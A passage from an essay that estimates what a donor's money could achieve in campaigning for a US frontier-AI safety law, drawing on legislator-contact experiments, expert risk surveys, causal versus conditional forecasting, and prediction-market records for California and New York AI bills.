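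The author would probably pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act (the frontier AI laws of California and New York), and thinks $3.1 million for a California bill "sounds like a great deal". The model covers only campaigns of ordinary size, so neither sum would guarantee a law. The $58 million figure means that $580,000 buys about a 1% chance.

The dollars also mostly represent the value of the time volunteers spend writing, not money spent. The author valued that time at roughly $26 a message, assuming that volunteers have higher incomes than average. Form letters would take about a tenth of the time but have less influence. A donor who pays a firm to connect callers, as the Michigan campaign did, would have a different cost.

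If the donor's $500,000 could buy messages at the model's price, it would raise the chance of winning a vote in Congress by about 0.9 percentage points, more than four times the 0.2 points in the invented example. Across the author's 90% interval for the cost, the increase would range from 0.1 to 12.5 points.

### Does the price hold for an AI law?

The estimate rests on two experiments on one bill each, which its author concedes is "not much to go on". The interval in the table is wide, but it reflects only the uncertainty within the model, and several of the model's assumptions may fail for a federal AI law.

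One possibility is that each message adds a fixed amount of influence. The Michigan experiment found no sign of this between 22 and 65 calls. Its 12-point effect works out to 0.55 points per call if divided by 22 calls, but 0.18 if divided by 65. In New Hampshire, 20 points from three emails is 6.7 points per email, about 36 times the lower Michigan figure. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, found that the volume of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones. The survey measured what legislators say they do, not how they vote, but it doesn't support a fixed effect per message.

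Congress also gets far more mail. If a campaign spread 19,000 messages evenly over Congress's 535 members, each would receive about 36. The post estimates that a member now gets perhaps 3,000 contacts a week, so 36 would be about 1% of a week's total. Some Senate offices get more than 25,000, according to *How congressional offices process constituent communication*. Most of that mail is presumably about other subjects, so 36 thoughtful letters about an obscure bill might still stand out, but 36 copies of one letter probably wouldn't. The Congressional Management Foundation reports in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* that identical form emails are clearly becoming less effective.

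The votes that are easiest to change may also matter least. Bergan expects smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, which are often the ones with close votes. Suppose half of all bills are low-profile, and calls win 12 extra votes on each, but each vote has only a 0.1% chance of being pivotal. The other half are contested, and calls win one extra vote with a 3% chance of being pivotal. The average chance of changing a bill's outcome is then about 2%. Multiplying the average number of votes won (6.5) by the average chance that a vote is pivotal (1.55%) would instead give 10%, nearly five times too high. The model in the post multiplies averages in much this way.

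The donor's bill would need more than a simple majority. Even if every Democrat supported it, it would need four Republican senators to end debate, and 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override a veto. If no Republican supported it at first and messages raised each one's chance of supporting it by the full 12 percentage points, the campaign could expect about five Republican votes in the Senate and 21 in the House. That would probably get the bill to the president's desk, but it wouldn't be enough to override his veto. And 12 points is optimistic for members of the president's own party on a bill he opposes.

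Calls to legislators would probably have less effect on a federal AI bill than they did in Michigan, because well-funded opponents would be making calls too. In Michigan, the coalition's main partner did little else on the bill during the experiment. Some of its allies lobbied and at least one conservative Christian group objected, but there was no large campaign against the bill.

Finally, the price is for changing the result of a vote, which is only one step toward a law. Michigan's House passed its anti-bullying bill in 2007, but the state government's press release *Granholm Renews Call for State Lawmakers to Pass Anti-Bullying Legislation* (2010) shows the governor still asking for such a law three years later. If a bill that passed one chamber because of a campaign had a 30% chance of becoming law, the price of a federal law would rise from $58 million to about $190 million. If agencies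 then carried out only half of such laws, the price of a law that was carried out would be nearly $390 million. These figures don't account for how much risk the law would remove.

The campaign could improve on these estimates by running its own experiment, as Bergan urges advocacy groups to do. It would only need to choose at random which of the members it considers persuadable to contact. But it would want to contact the most important members whether or not they were selected. Camp and colleagues had to leave party leaders out of one experiment for this reason, and they excluded chamber leaders and holders of key committee posts from another. These members can decide whether a bill gets a vote, and the experiments don't measure what it takes to persuade them.

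## Expert surveys that forecast policies and their effects

Experiments on legislators can help the donor estimate how many votes a campaign might win, but not how much a law would lower the risk of catastrophe or how high that risk is to begin with. For those estimates, the donor has to rely on judgment. One systematic way to collect judgments is to ask many informed people for probabilities and compare their answers.

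*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) covers more of the formula than any other survey, though its subject is nuclear war. It asked 110 nuclear weapons experts and 41 superforecasters how likely a nuclear catastrophe is, how much particular policies would reduce the risk, how likely governments are to carry those policies out, and how much $500 million would improve the odds. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments about world events. The study was a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops and tests forecasting methods, and Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk.

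### What the nuclear study asked

A "nuclear catastrophe" meant nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Most came from universities and think tanks, and very few came from eastern Europe or East Asia. The median participant spent nine hours on the questions and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers.

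Participants completed two surveys in 2024. In the first, they estimated the baseline risk and how it would change if various events happened by 2030. The second covered 23 policies, and everyone answered questions about six of them. Each policy came with a description of what governments would have to do and by when. For example, the crisis communications network would be an encrypted system that let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk to each other directly, even after an attack had damaged ordinary communications. It counted as implemented only if all of those states were actively taking part. The chance of implementation therefore covers both adopting the policy and carrying it out, which are separate factors in the formula.

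Participants then estimated that chance again, supposing that a nonprofit had received $500 million to get the policy implemented. The second answer minus the first is their estimate of how much the money would raise the chance, which the donor needs and can't get from counts of past bills.

| Crisis communications network | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
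| Share of that risk the network would remove | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that the network is established | 15% | 10% |
| The same chance with $500 million of funding | 25% | 18% |

Optimists about the network often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case where communication between leaders mattered. Sceptics pointed out that some states haven't used existing hotlines, and that a network doesn't address the reasons countries might go to war. Several also thought it would be difficult to get every nuclear-armed state to join.

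### Multiplying the answers

Williams and colleagues didn't calculate the difference the $500 million would make, but the formula can be applied to these figures. On the experts' medians, the network would remove 25% of a 5% risk, or 1.25 percentage points. The money would raise the chance of getting the network by 10 percentage points, so it would lower the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 1.25% × 10%, which is 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800. The superforecasters' medians give 1% × 15% × 8%, which is 0.012 percentage points, or about 1 in 8,300.

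If every dollar had the same effect, each $1 million would lower the probability by 2.5 in a million on the experts' figures and 0.24 in a million on the superforecasters'. A gift of $500,000 would make a difference of 1 in 800,000 or 1 in 8.3 million, respectively. In the invented AI campaign, the same gift made a difference of 1 in 100,000, mostly because the campaign raised the chance of adoption by ten percentage points for $25 million. The nuclear experts thought the same rise would cost $500 million, although they were considering an agreement among all the nuclear powers rather than a law in one country.

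The two groups' results differ by a factor of ten. They disagree more about the baseline risk than about how well policy works. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of five, while their estimates of what the network would do and what the money would buy, taken together, differ by a factor of only two.

The same calculation for all six policies gives a wide range:

| Policy | Experts' medians | Superforecasters' medians |
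|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the risk of accidental nuclear use | 1 in 670 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Crisis communications network | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,300 |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Banning new production of material for weapons | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 83,000 |

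Each figure is how much spending $500 million on that policy would reduce the probability of catastrophe. The third policy, which also concerns AI governance, is for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to agree on a way to assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, and to suspend the uses they judge too dangerous. The median expert thought this would remove 20% of the risk of catastrophe, and that $500 million would raise the chance of the policy happening from 20% to 30%. The median superforecaster thought it would remove 7% of the risk, and that the money would raise the chance from 9% to 12%.

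### How far to trust the products

Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. They asked only about wars that kill more than 10 million people, so a war that killed 11 million counted the same as one that killed billions. If much of a policy's value lies in preventing the very largest wars, the survey doesn't measure that value. The products above help estimate how large a difference someone might expect to make, but they can't be used to rank nuclear policy against other causes.

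Multiplying medians is also a problem, because the result usually isn't the median of the experts' individual products. Suppose three experts put the baseline risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and think a policy would remove 25%, 10% and 40% of it, respectively. Their estimates of the reduction are 0.25, 0.5 and 8 percentage points, with a median of 0.5. Multiplying the median risk (5%) by the median share removed (25%) gives 1.25 points, which matches none of their estimates.

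This happened in the nuclear study. When Williams and colleagues calculated the reduction separately for each expert, the median reduction from the crisis network was 0.85 percentage points instead of 1.25. Similarly, funding raises the experts' median chance of implementation from 15% to 25%, a relative increase of two-thirds, but the median of their individual relative increases was 40%. With these figures, the donor's $500 million makes a difference of about 1 in 2,000. The superforecasters' equivalent is about 1 in 33,000. Both figures are still one median multiplied by another. The proper method would be to multiply each person's own answers together and then summarise the results.

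If the donor thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, they should use the average estimate instead of the median, and the average is higher. A quarter of the experts thought the network would reduce the risk by at least 4.4 points and none thought it would increase the risk, so the average is at least 1.3 points. But that average depends largely on the most alarmed experts, and there is some reason to doubt them. As an early and tentative test of accuracy, Williams and colleagues asked everyone to guess the median expert's forecast of catastrophe. The third of experts who guessed worst had put the risk at a median of 25%, compared with 2% for the third who guessed best.

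The per-million figures also depend on the assumption that the first million dollars does as much as the last. Participants only considered $500 million, so their answers don't support any particular estimate of what a smaller budget would achieve. If half the benefit came from the first $50 million, each of those millions would be worth five times the average. But $1 million might achieve nothing if a campaign needs staff in every nuclear-armed country before any government pays attention.

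The deadlines also differ slightly, because participants judged the network's effect assuming it would be ready by 2030, but judged its chance of being established by 2033. A network that opened in 2033 would have 12 years instead of 15 to prevent a war before 2045, which might reduce its effect by about a fifth.

These corrections are small compared with the disagreement among the experts. The middle half of their estimates for the crisis network ran from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points, a factor of 220. For superforecasters, the range was 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points. A donor who quoted "1 in 800" without that spread would be omitting that most of the group's estimates weren't close to this central estimate.

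### Surveys about AI policy

Surveys about AI have covered fewer parts of the formula. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The workshop compared policies for reducing the risk from misaligned AI. About 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. The organisers based the questions on possible US government policies and ways leading AI labs could coordinate.

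The workshop produced some conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some event occurs. In one pair, participants gave a 51% or a 68% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030, depending on whether policies on AI hardware were in place. These forecasts cover only a step toward lower risk, so the donor would still need to know how much safer the world is with fewer leading developers, and people disagree about whether it is safer at all.

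Metaculus said the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more evidence or thought could easily change them. Each question had five or six forecasters, so one person changing their mind could also move the median. The forecasts are best read as what a small, well-informed group believed in spring 2023.

A much larger panel has since estimated how AI risk changes when governments and companies try to reduce it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between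 34 and 163 raters.

They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. The highest level of harm, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things such as democracy or privacy. These were the average probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts considered most severe:

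| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | 22% to 61% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of each risk would be removed if governments and companies did everything they sensibly might, as the scenario describes. For the first four risks it is between 39% and 58%. A single law would be only part of that effort, so its effect in the donor's formula should be smaller. The invented example assumed that a federal law would remove 10% of the risk. If the law accounted for a fifth of the scenario's reduction, it would remove about 9% of the risk from dangerous capabilities,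 close to the invented figure. The fifth is a guess, because nobody asked the experts what one law would contribute.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. They didn't ask which mitigations would work, or how likely governments were to adopt any of them. Some experts may not have been thinking about particular policies at all. The average rating on the five-point severity scale fell by a similar amount, between 0.36 and 0.53 points, for each of the 24 risks, from cyberattacks to unemployment. Real policies would presumably help much more with some of these risks than with others. The similar drops could arise if experts simply assumed that people would try harder and lowered every rating by about the same amount.

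The donor would also be mistaken to multiply the 21.5% in the baseline column by 8 billion lives, because an AI-related loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe here and might kill nobody. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of that gap may exist because the Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists, who may be more worried than other experts. The probabilities for different risks also can't be added, because one event could belong to several categories.

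Some newer surveys use narrower questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on 46 experts and 22 forecasters who estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again assuming that AI models had reached certain capabilities, and that various mitigations were in place. One of the capabilities, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza. Participants have much less room to interpret a question differently when it specifies the capability, the harm and the year than when it uses a phrase like "pragmatic efforts".

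The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts that makes forecasts in regular waves. In the wave covered by *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, as well as the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe. The first forecast is about adoption and can eventually be checked against what governments do. But we can't tell from either forecast how much such a restriction would lower the risk.

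Policymakers need forecasts of this last kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because most forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. It recommends conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies. These would be an improvement, but they don't automatically measure the effect of a decision.

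### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A conditional forecast describes the world in which a policy is adopted, which may differ from the world without it in many other ways. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident in the next few years. An accident would make Congress much more likely to pass a safety law. It would also be a sign that AI systems are hard to control, so the risk of catastrophe would be higher with or without the law. Suppose also that the law would remove a tenth of the risk whether or not an accident happens.

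| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 18% | 4.5% |

In 1,000 futures that follow these odds, the law passes in 200, of which 120 have an accident and 80 don't. About 25 of those 200 (12.6%) end in catastrophe. The law doesn't pass in the other 800, and 52 of those (6.5%) end in catastrophe. A forecaster who understood the situation perfectly would therefore put the risk at 12.6% if the law passes and 6.5% if it doesn't. Anyone who read these as causal estimates would wrongly conclude that the law nearly doubles the risk, when it reduces it.

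To find the law's effect, the donor has to compare the same futures with and without it. There would be 72 catastrophes if Congress passed the law in all 1,000 futures and 80 if it passed the law in none, so the law lowers the risk from 8% to 7.2%. Statisticians write the forecaster's answer as P(catastrophe | law), the probability of catastrophe given that the law passes. The causal quantity is P(catastrophe | do(law)), the probability if someone makes the law pass without changing anything that came before. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses his methods for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions as a basis for modelling AI risk.

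The error can also make a policy look better than it is. Williams and colleagues use the example of an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia, which might reduce the risk of nuclear war by limiting the number of weapons. But an agreement would also be evidence that relations between the countries had improved, and better relations would make war less likely even if the agreement did nothing. An international treaty on AI would raise the same difficulty, because rival governments are most likely to sign one when they already trust each other somewhat.

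For this reason, participants in the second nuclear survey were told to count only what the policy itself would cause, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. The first survey didn't need this instruction, because its questions were about what different events would mean for the risk. The Delphi study's scenarios fall between the two. Experts had to suppose that governments and companies were making pragmatic efforts, but in a world where that happens, the public may also be more worried, or developers may compete less intensely. Those differences could account for some of the drop from 21.5% to 12%.

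Respondents may not ignore a signal even when told to, so it may help to describe how the policy comes about. A survey could ask for the risk of catastrophe if a bill passes the Senate by one vote, and again if it fails by one vote. Events before the vote are nearly identical in both cases, so any difference in the answers should mostly reflect the effect respondents expect the law to have.

This wording also helps the donor, whose money matters only in futures where the outcome is close. In the example, those might mostly be futures with an accident, where the law lowers the risk by two percentage points, compared with an average of 0.8 points across all futures. The estimate the donor needs could therefore be more than twice the average effect, even though both are causal estimates.

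A survey could also ask about the complicating factor directly. Participants would estimate the risk with and without the law, first assuming that an accident has happened and then assuming that it hasn't, and someone else would average the results. This works only for complications that the survey's designers think of, and each one doubles the number of questions. Jackson and colleagues describe a more elaborate version called a Bayesian network, which represents a chain of causes and the probability of each step given the ones before it. They write that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated probabilities for such a network, and that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it difficult to use for choosing between policies.

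Careful causal wording makes a forecast harder to score. If Congress passes the law, anyone can compare what follows with the forecasts that assumed it would pass, and set aside the ones that assumed it would fail. A causal forecast can't be checked this way, because even if the crisis communications network opens in 2033 and no nuclear catastrophe occurs by 2045, nobody will know whether the network removed 25% of the risk, 15% or none.

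## Forecasts of AI policy checked against what happened

Forecasts of whether a law will pass are easier to check. Since 2024, governors and legislators have decided whether to enact several AI bills for which forecasters had already published probabilities. These cases give the donor early evidence of how well people forecast adoption.

Most of the forecasts come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and prediction markets such as Manifold. Forecasting platforms combine the probabilities people submit into one number. Traders in prediction markets buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. Manifold traders mostly use play money, so they usually lose no real money when they are wrong.

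A forecast made weeks or months before a question closes is a better test than the closing value, because the answer is often public by then. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) ended at 1%, and the bill did not become law. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), three Metaculus users, asked in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* about the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. That question ended at 99%, and the answer was yes. Both numbers are closing values, so they may reflect answers that were already public.

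### Four decisions on AI laws

Forecasters correctly expected no federal law regulating AI in 2025. Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* stood at 5% that January, with only four forecasters, and at 1% by mid-October. The research organisation RAND runs a similar site, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where the outcome of *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was also no. Forecasters there gave such a law a 1% chance in both July and early December, according to the site's *Forecasted Questions*.

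That success depends partly on how the question was worded. The RAND question counted only laws that put binding requirements on AI systems or their development. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, became law in May 2025. It is the only enacted bill in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills. RAND's staff classed it as a law about content, so it didn't count. If the question had covered any federal law about AI, the answer would have been yes by May.

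In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Nine days earlier, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance that he would veto the bill, 17% that he would sign it and 6% that it would become law without his signature. Traders had been less sure earlier. The person who started the forum thread *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* asked why the market was so high when the base rate for vetoes was about 15%. Others replied that the bill was unusually controversial and that Newsom had national ambitions. One of them put the chance of a veto at about 60% and another at about 80%. In this case, the forecasts furthest from the base rate were the most accurate.

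Newsom signed the weaker SB 53 a year later (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was at 51% in January, 47% in June and 52% in September, with no more than 13 people trading. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a critic of SB 1047, gave a roughly 75% chance of a signature by the end of September in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published early that month. Newsom signed on the 29th but had until mid-October, so Ball's forecast could easily have missed the date even though the bill became law.

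New York's RAISE Act was harder to predict. On Manifold, the chance of a New York AI safety bill in 2025 was about 25% in January and June, and had risen to 63% by September, after the legislature had passed the act. Around the end of November, Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) showed 59%, up 28 points in one day. In mid-December, days before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* showed only a 43% chance that it would become law.

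Some of the doubt behind that 43% was about what would count as success. Hochul's office was negotiating changes that would bring the act closer to SB 53, and the market's creator had announced that a near copy of SB 53 would count as a failure. After the signing, the creator thought the new text overlapped little with the original and wasn't sure how to settle the market. The creator sold their own shares, gave both versions to two AI models and asked whether they were the same bill. Both models answered yes, so Manifold traders who had bet on the act won.

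| Event | Probability given | Time before the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law regulating AI by end of 2025 | 5% (Metaculus) | about 1 year | No law |
| | 1% (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 5½ months | |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 23% (Manifold) | 9 days | Vetoed |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | 51% (Manifold) | about 8 months | SB 53 signed |
| SB 53 signed by end of September 2025 | 75% (Dean Ball) | about 4 weeks | Signed |
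| New York AI safety bill in 2025 | 25% (Manifold) | about 11 months | RAISE Act signed |
| RAISE Act becomes law | 59% (Good Judgment Open) | about 3 weeks | Signed |
| | 43% (Manifold) | a few days | |

Forecasters also followed an attempt by Congress to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* argued about whether Senate budget rules allowed the moratorium. A handful of Republicans objected to it, citing deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

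State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* revisits a prediction that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws, and State of AI counts half of the prediction as resolved. But the prediction included no probability, so nobody can say how much credit it deserves.

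### What so few cases can show

The usual way to score forecasts like these is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Someone who gives a law a 75% chance of passing scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if it passes. Someone who answers 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it passes.

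The average score for these four decisions depends on which forecasts are included. Using the earliest forecast for each gives 0.21, barely better than always answering 50%. Three of the decisions also have later forecasts, and using those from the RAND crowd, Ball and Good Judgment Open gives 0.07, which is very good. Replacing Good Judgment Open's 59% with Manifold's 43% raises the average to 0.11, although the two forecasts were made only a few weeks apart.

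The outcomes are also weak evidence about bias. The four earliest probabilities add up to 1.04, so the expected number of laws was about one, and there were two. If the probabilities were exactly right and the decisions independent, there would still be two or more laws 27% of the time. The decisions weren't independent, since one governor made two of them. People also tend to open markets on bills that look uncertain or important, so the record contains few of the obscure bills that make up most of a legislature's work.

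The donor could learn more from a larger record of forecasts. If a forecaster gave 100 bills a 10% chance each, and each really had that chance, between 4 and 16 would usually pass. The donor could then catch a forecaster whose bills pass 30% of the time, but might not notice one whose bills pass 7% of the time. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, of which 219 (21%) were signed into law. Forecasts for even a tenth of those bills would make a useful test.

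The best available forecasts on the donor's own question have not yet resolved. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. In May 2026, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* stood at 26% for a statute or executive order that sets a new safety requirement in 2026. The shorter window should have a lower probability, so either opinion shifted between the two dates or the two groups of forecasters disagreed.

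The donor can't use either figure directly in the formula. Both include executive orders, so the chance of a law is lower. Both also reflect whatever campaigning the forecasters expected, so they are closer to the chance of adoption with the campaign than without it.

### Checking a very small probability

Suppose someone claims that bills of a certain kind pass less than one time in a thousand, and every such bill so far has failed. How many failures would it take to support the claim? If the true chance of success is *p* and the bills are independent, then:

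> **chance of no successes in *n* attempts** = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, 100 straight failures have a 90% chance of happening, so they are little evidence that the true rate is lower. The chance of seeing only failures falls to 5% after about 3,000 attempts, which is enough to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand. In general, reaching that confidence for any small *p* takes about 3/*p* straight failures.

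| To show the rate is below | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

If each two-year Congress counts as one attempt at a federal frontier AI law, 3,000 failures would take 6,000 years. Even that record would only put an upper limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds, because a chance of one in a billion would produce the same record.

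A tiny probability is much easier to refute. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent bills a 1 in 1,000 chance and one of them passes, something has happened that the forecast gave about a 1% chance, and the forecaster was probably wrong. Two of the three state bills in the table became law, so anyone who had given frontier AI laws a 1 in 1,000 chance in every legislature should have changed their mind by the end of 2025.

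Scoring rules help with small probabilities only when there are many cases. On average, a forecaster who says *q* when the true chance is *p* has a Brier score (*q* − *p*)² worse than one who says *p*. This penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, but the relative error in a donor's expected-value calculation depends on their ratio. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1% scores worse by only 0.009², or 0.000081, yet makes the expected value ten times too high. One who says 50% when the truth is 60% scores worse by 0.01, over 120 times as much, but makes the expected value only a sixth too low.

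### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Most forecasters of AI policy have been recording probabilities for only a few years. The best evidence about longer periods comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, which scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997 against outcomes known by 2022. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change within those periods.

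Specialists in nuclear proliferation had a better average Brier score on nuclear questions than everyone else (0.034 against 0.057). Over 10 and 25 years, they also beat a formula that always gave the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), though both groups beat the base rate. Accuracy fell for longer-range forecasts in both subjects, but about 2.5 times faster for borders. Averaging many people's forecasts helped, especially over 25 years.

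This is evidence of long-range skill, though Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading much into it. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, the period was calm, and the samples were small. AI policy is perhaps more like changes to national borders, where a sudden political change can invalidate an expert's reasoning, than like the spread of nuclear weapons, where a country needs years of visible preparation.

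The study also can't show whether anyone is good at small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and were told to round down to zero if the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who thought an event had a 4% chance would have given the same answer, and received the same score, as someone who thought it had a one-in-a-million chance.

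One of the questions resembled the problem of forecasting AI catastrophe. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse than the others if any had been used, and 25 years without a nuclear attack doesn't show which group estimated the risk correctly. The specialists' better score doesn't help with longer periods either, because the two groups gave almost the same chance for the next century, 40% and 42%.

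### The case against extinction probabilities

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In the essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by asking for trust in their own judgment, and that none of these works for extinction from AI.

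Induction means reasoning from past cases, as car insurers do. Human extinction has no past cases, which makes it an extreme example of the reference-class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deduction starts from a trusted model of how the event would come about. It works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable model for AI, because the risk depends on future technology and on what governments do about it.

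That leaves judgment, and people's judgments vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

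Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster is wrong only about events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one in a hundred, and each mistake affects the score very little. An observer would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the Brier score, or about a hundred million on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

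Those totals are so large because almost all the events are irrelevant to the test. If the same two people forecast only very unlikely events, the one with the 1% floor would be predicting one success in every hundred. By the rule above, 299 straight failures would be enough to reject that prediction. This is hard to test for extinction because nobody has hundreds of comparable events, but Congress produces thousands of bills with very little chance of passing. Someone who gave each of those bills a 1% chance would soon look too optimistic if only one in a thousand passed.

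Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also discourages very low numbers, because the penalty for giving zero to an event that happens is infinite. This last point is weaker than the others, because a forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for an expected-value calculation.

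### Whether a poor number is better than none

People who defend these forecasts usually accept that they are rough. Their main reply is that anyone who takes a position on AI policy already relies on some estimate of the risk. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is a claim about how policy affects that risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. A commenter objected that the risk could also be high, so governments should want policies that would help in that case too.

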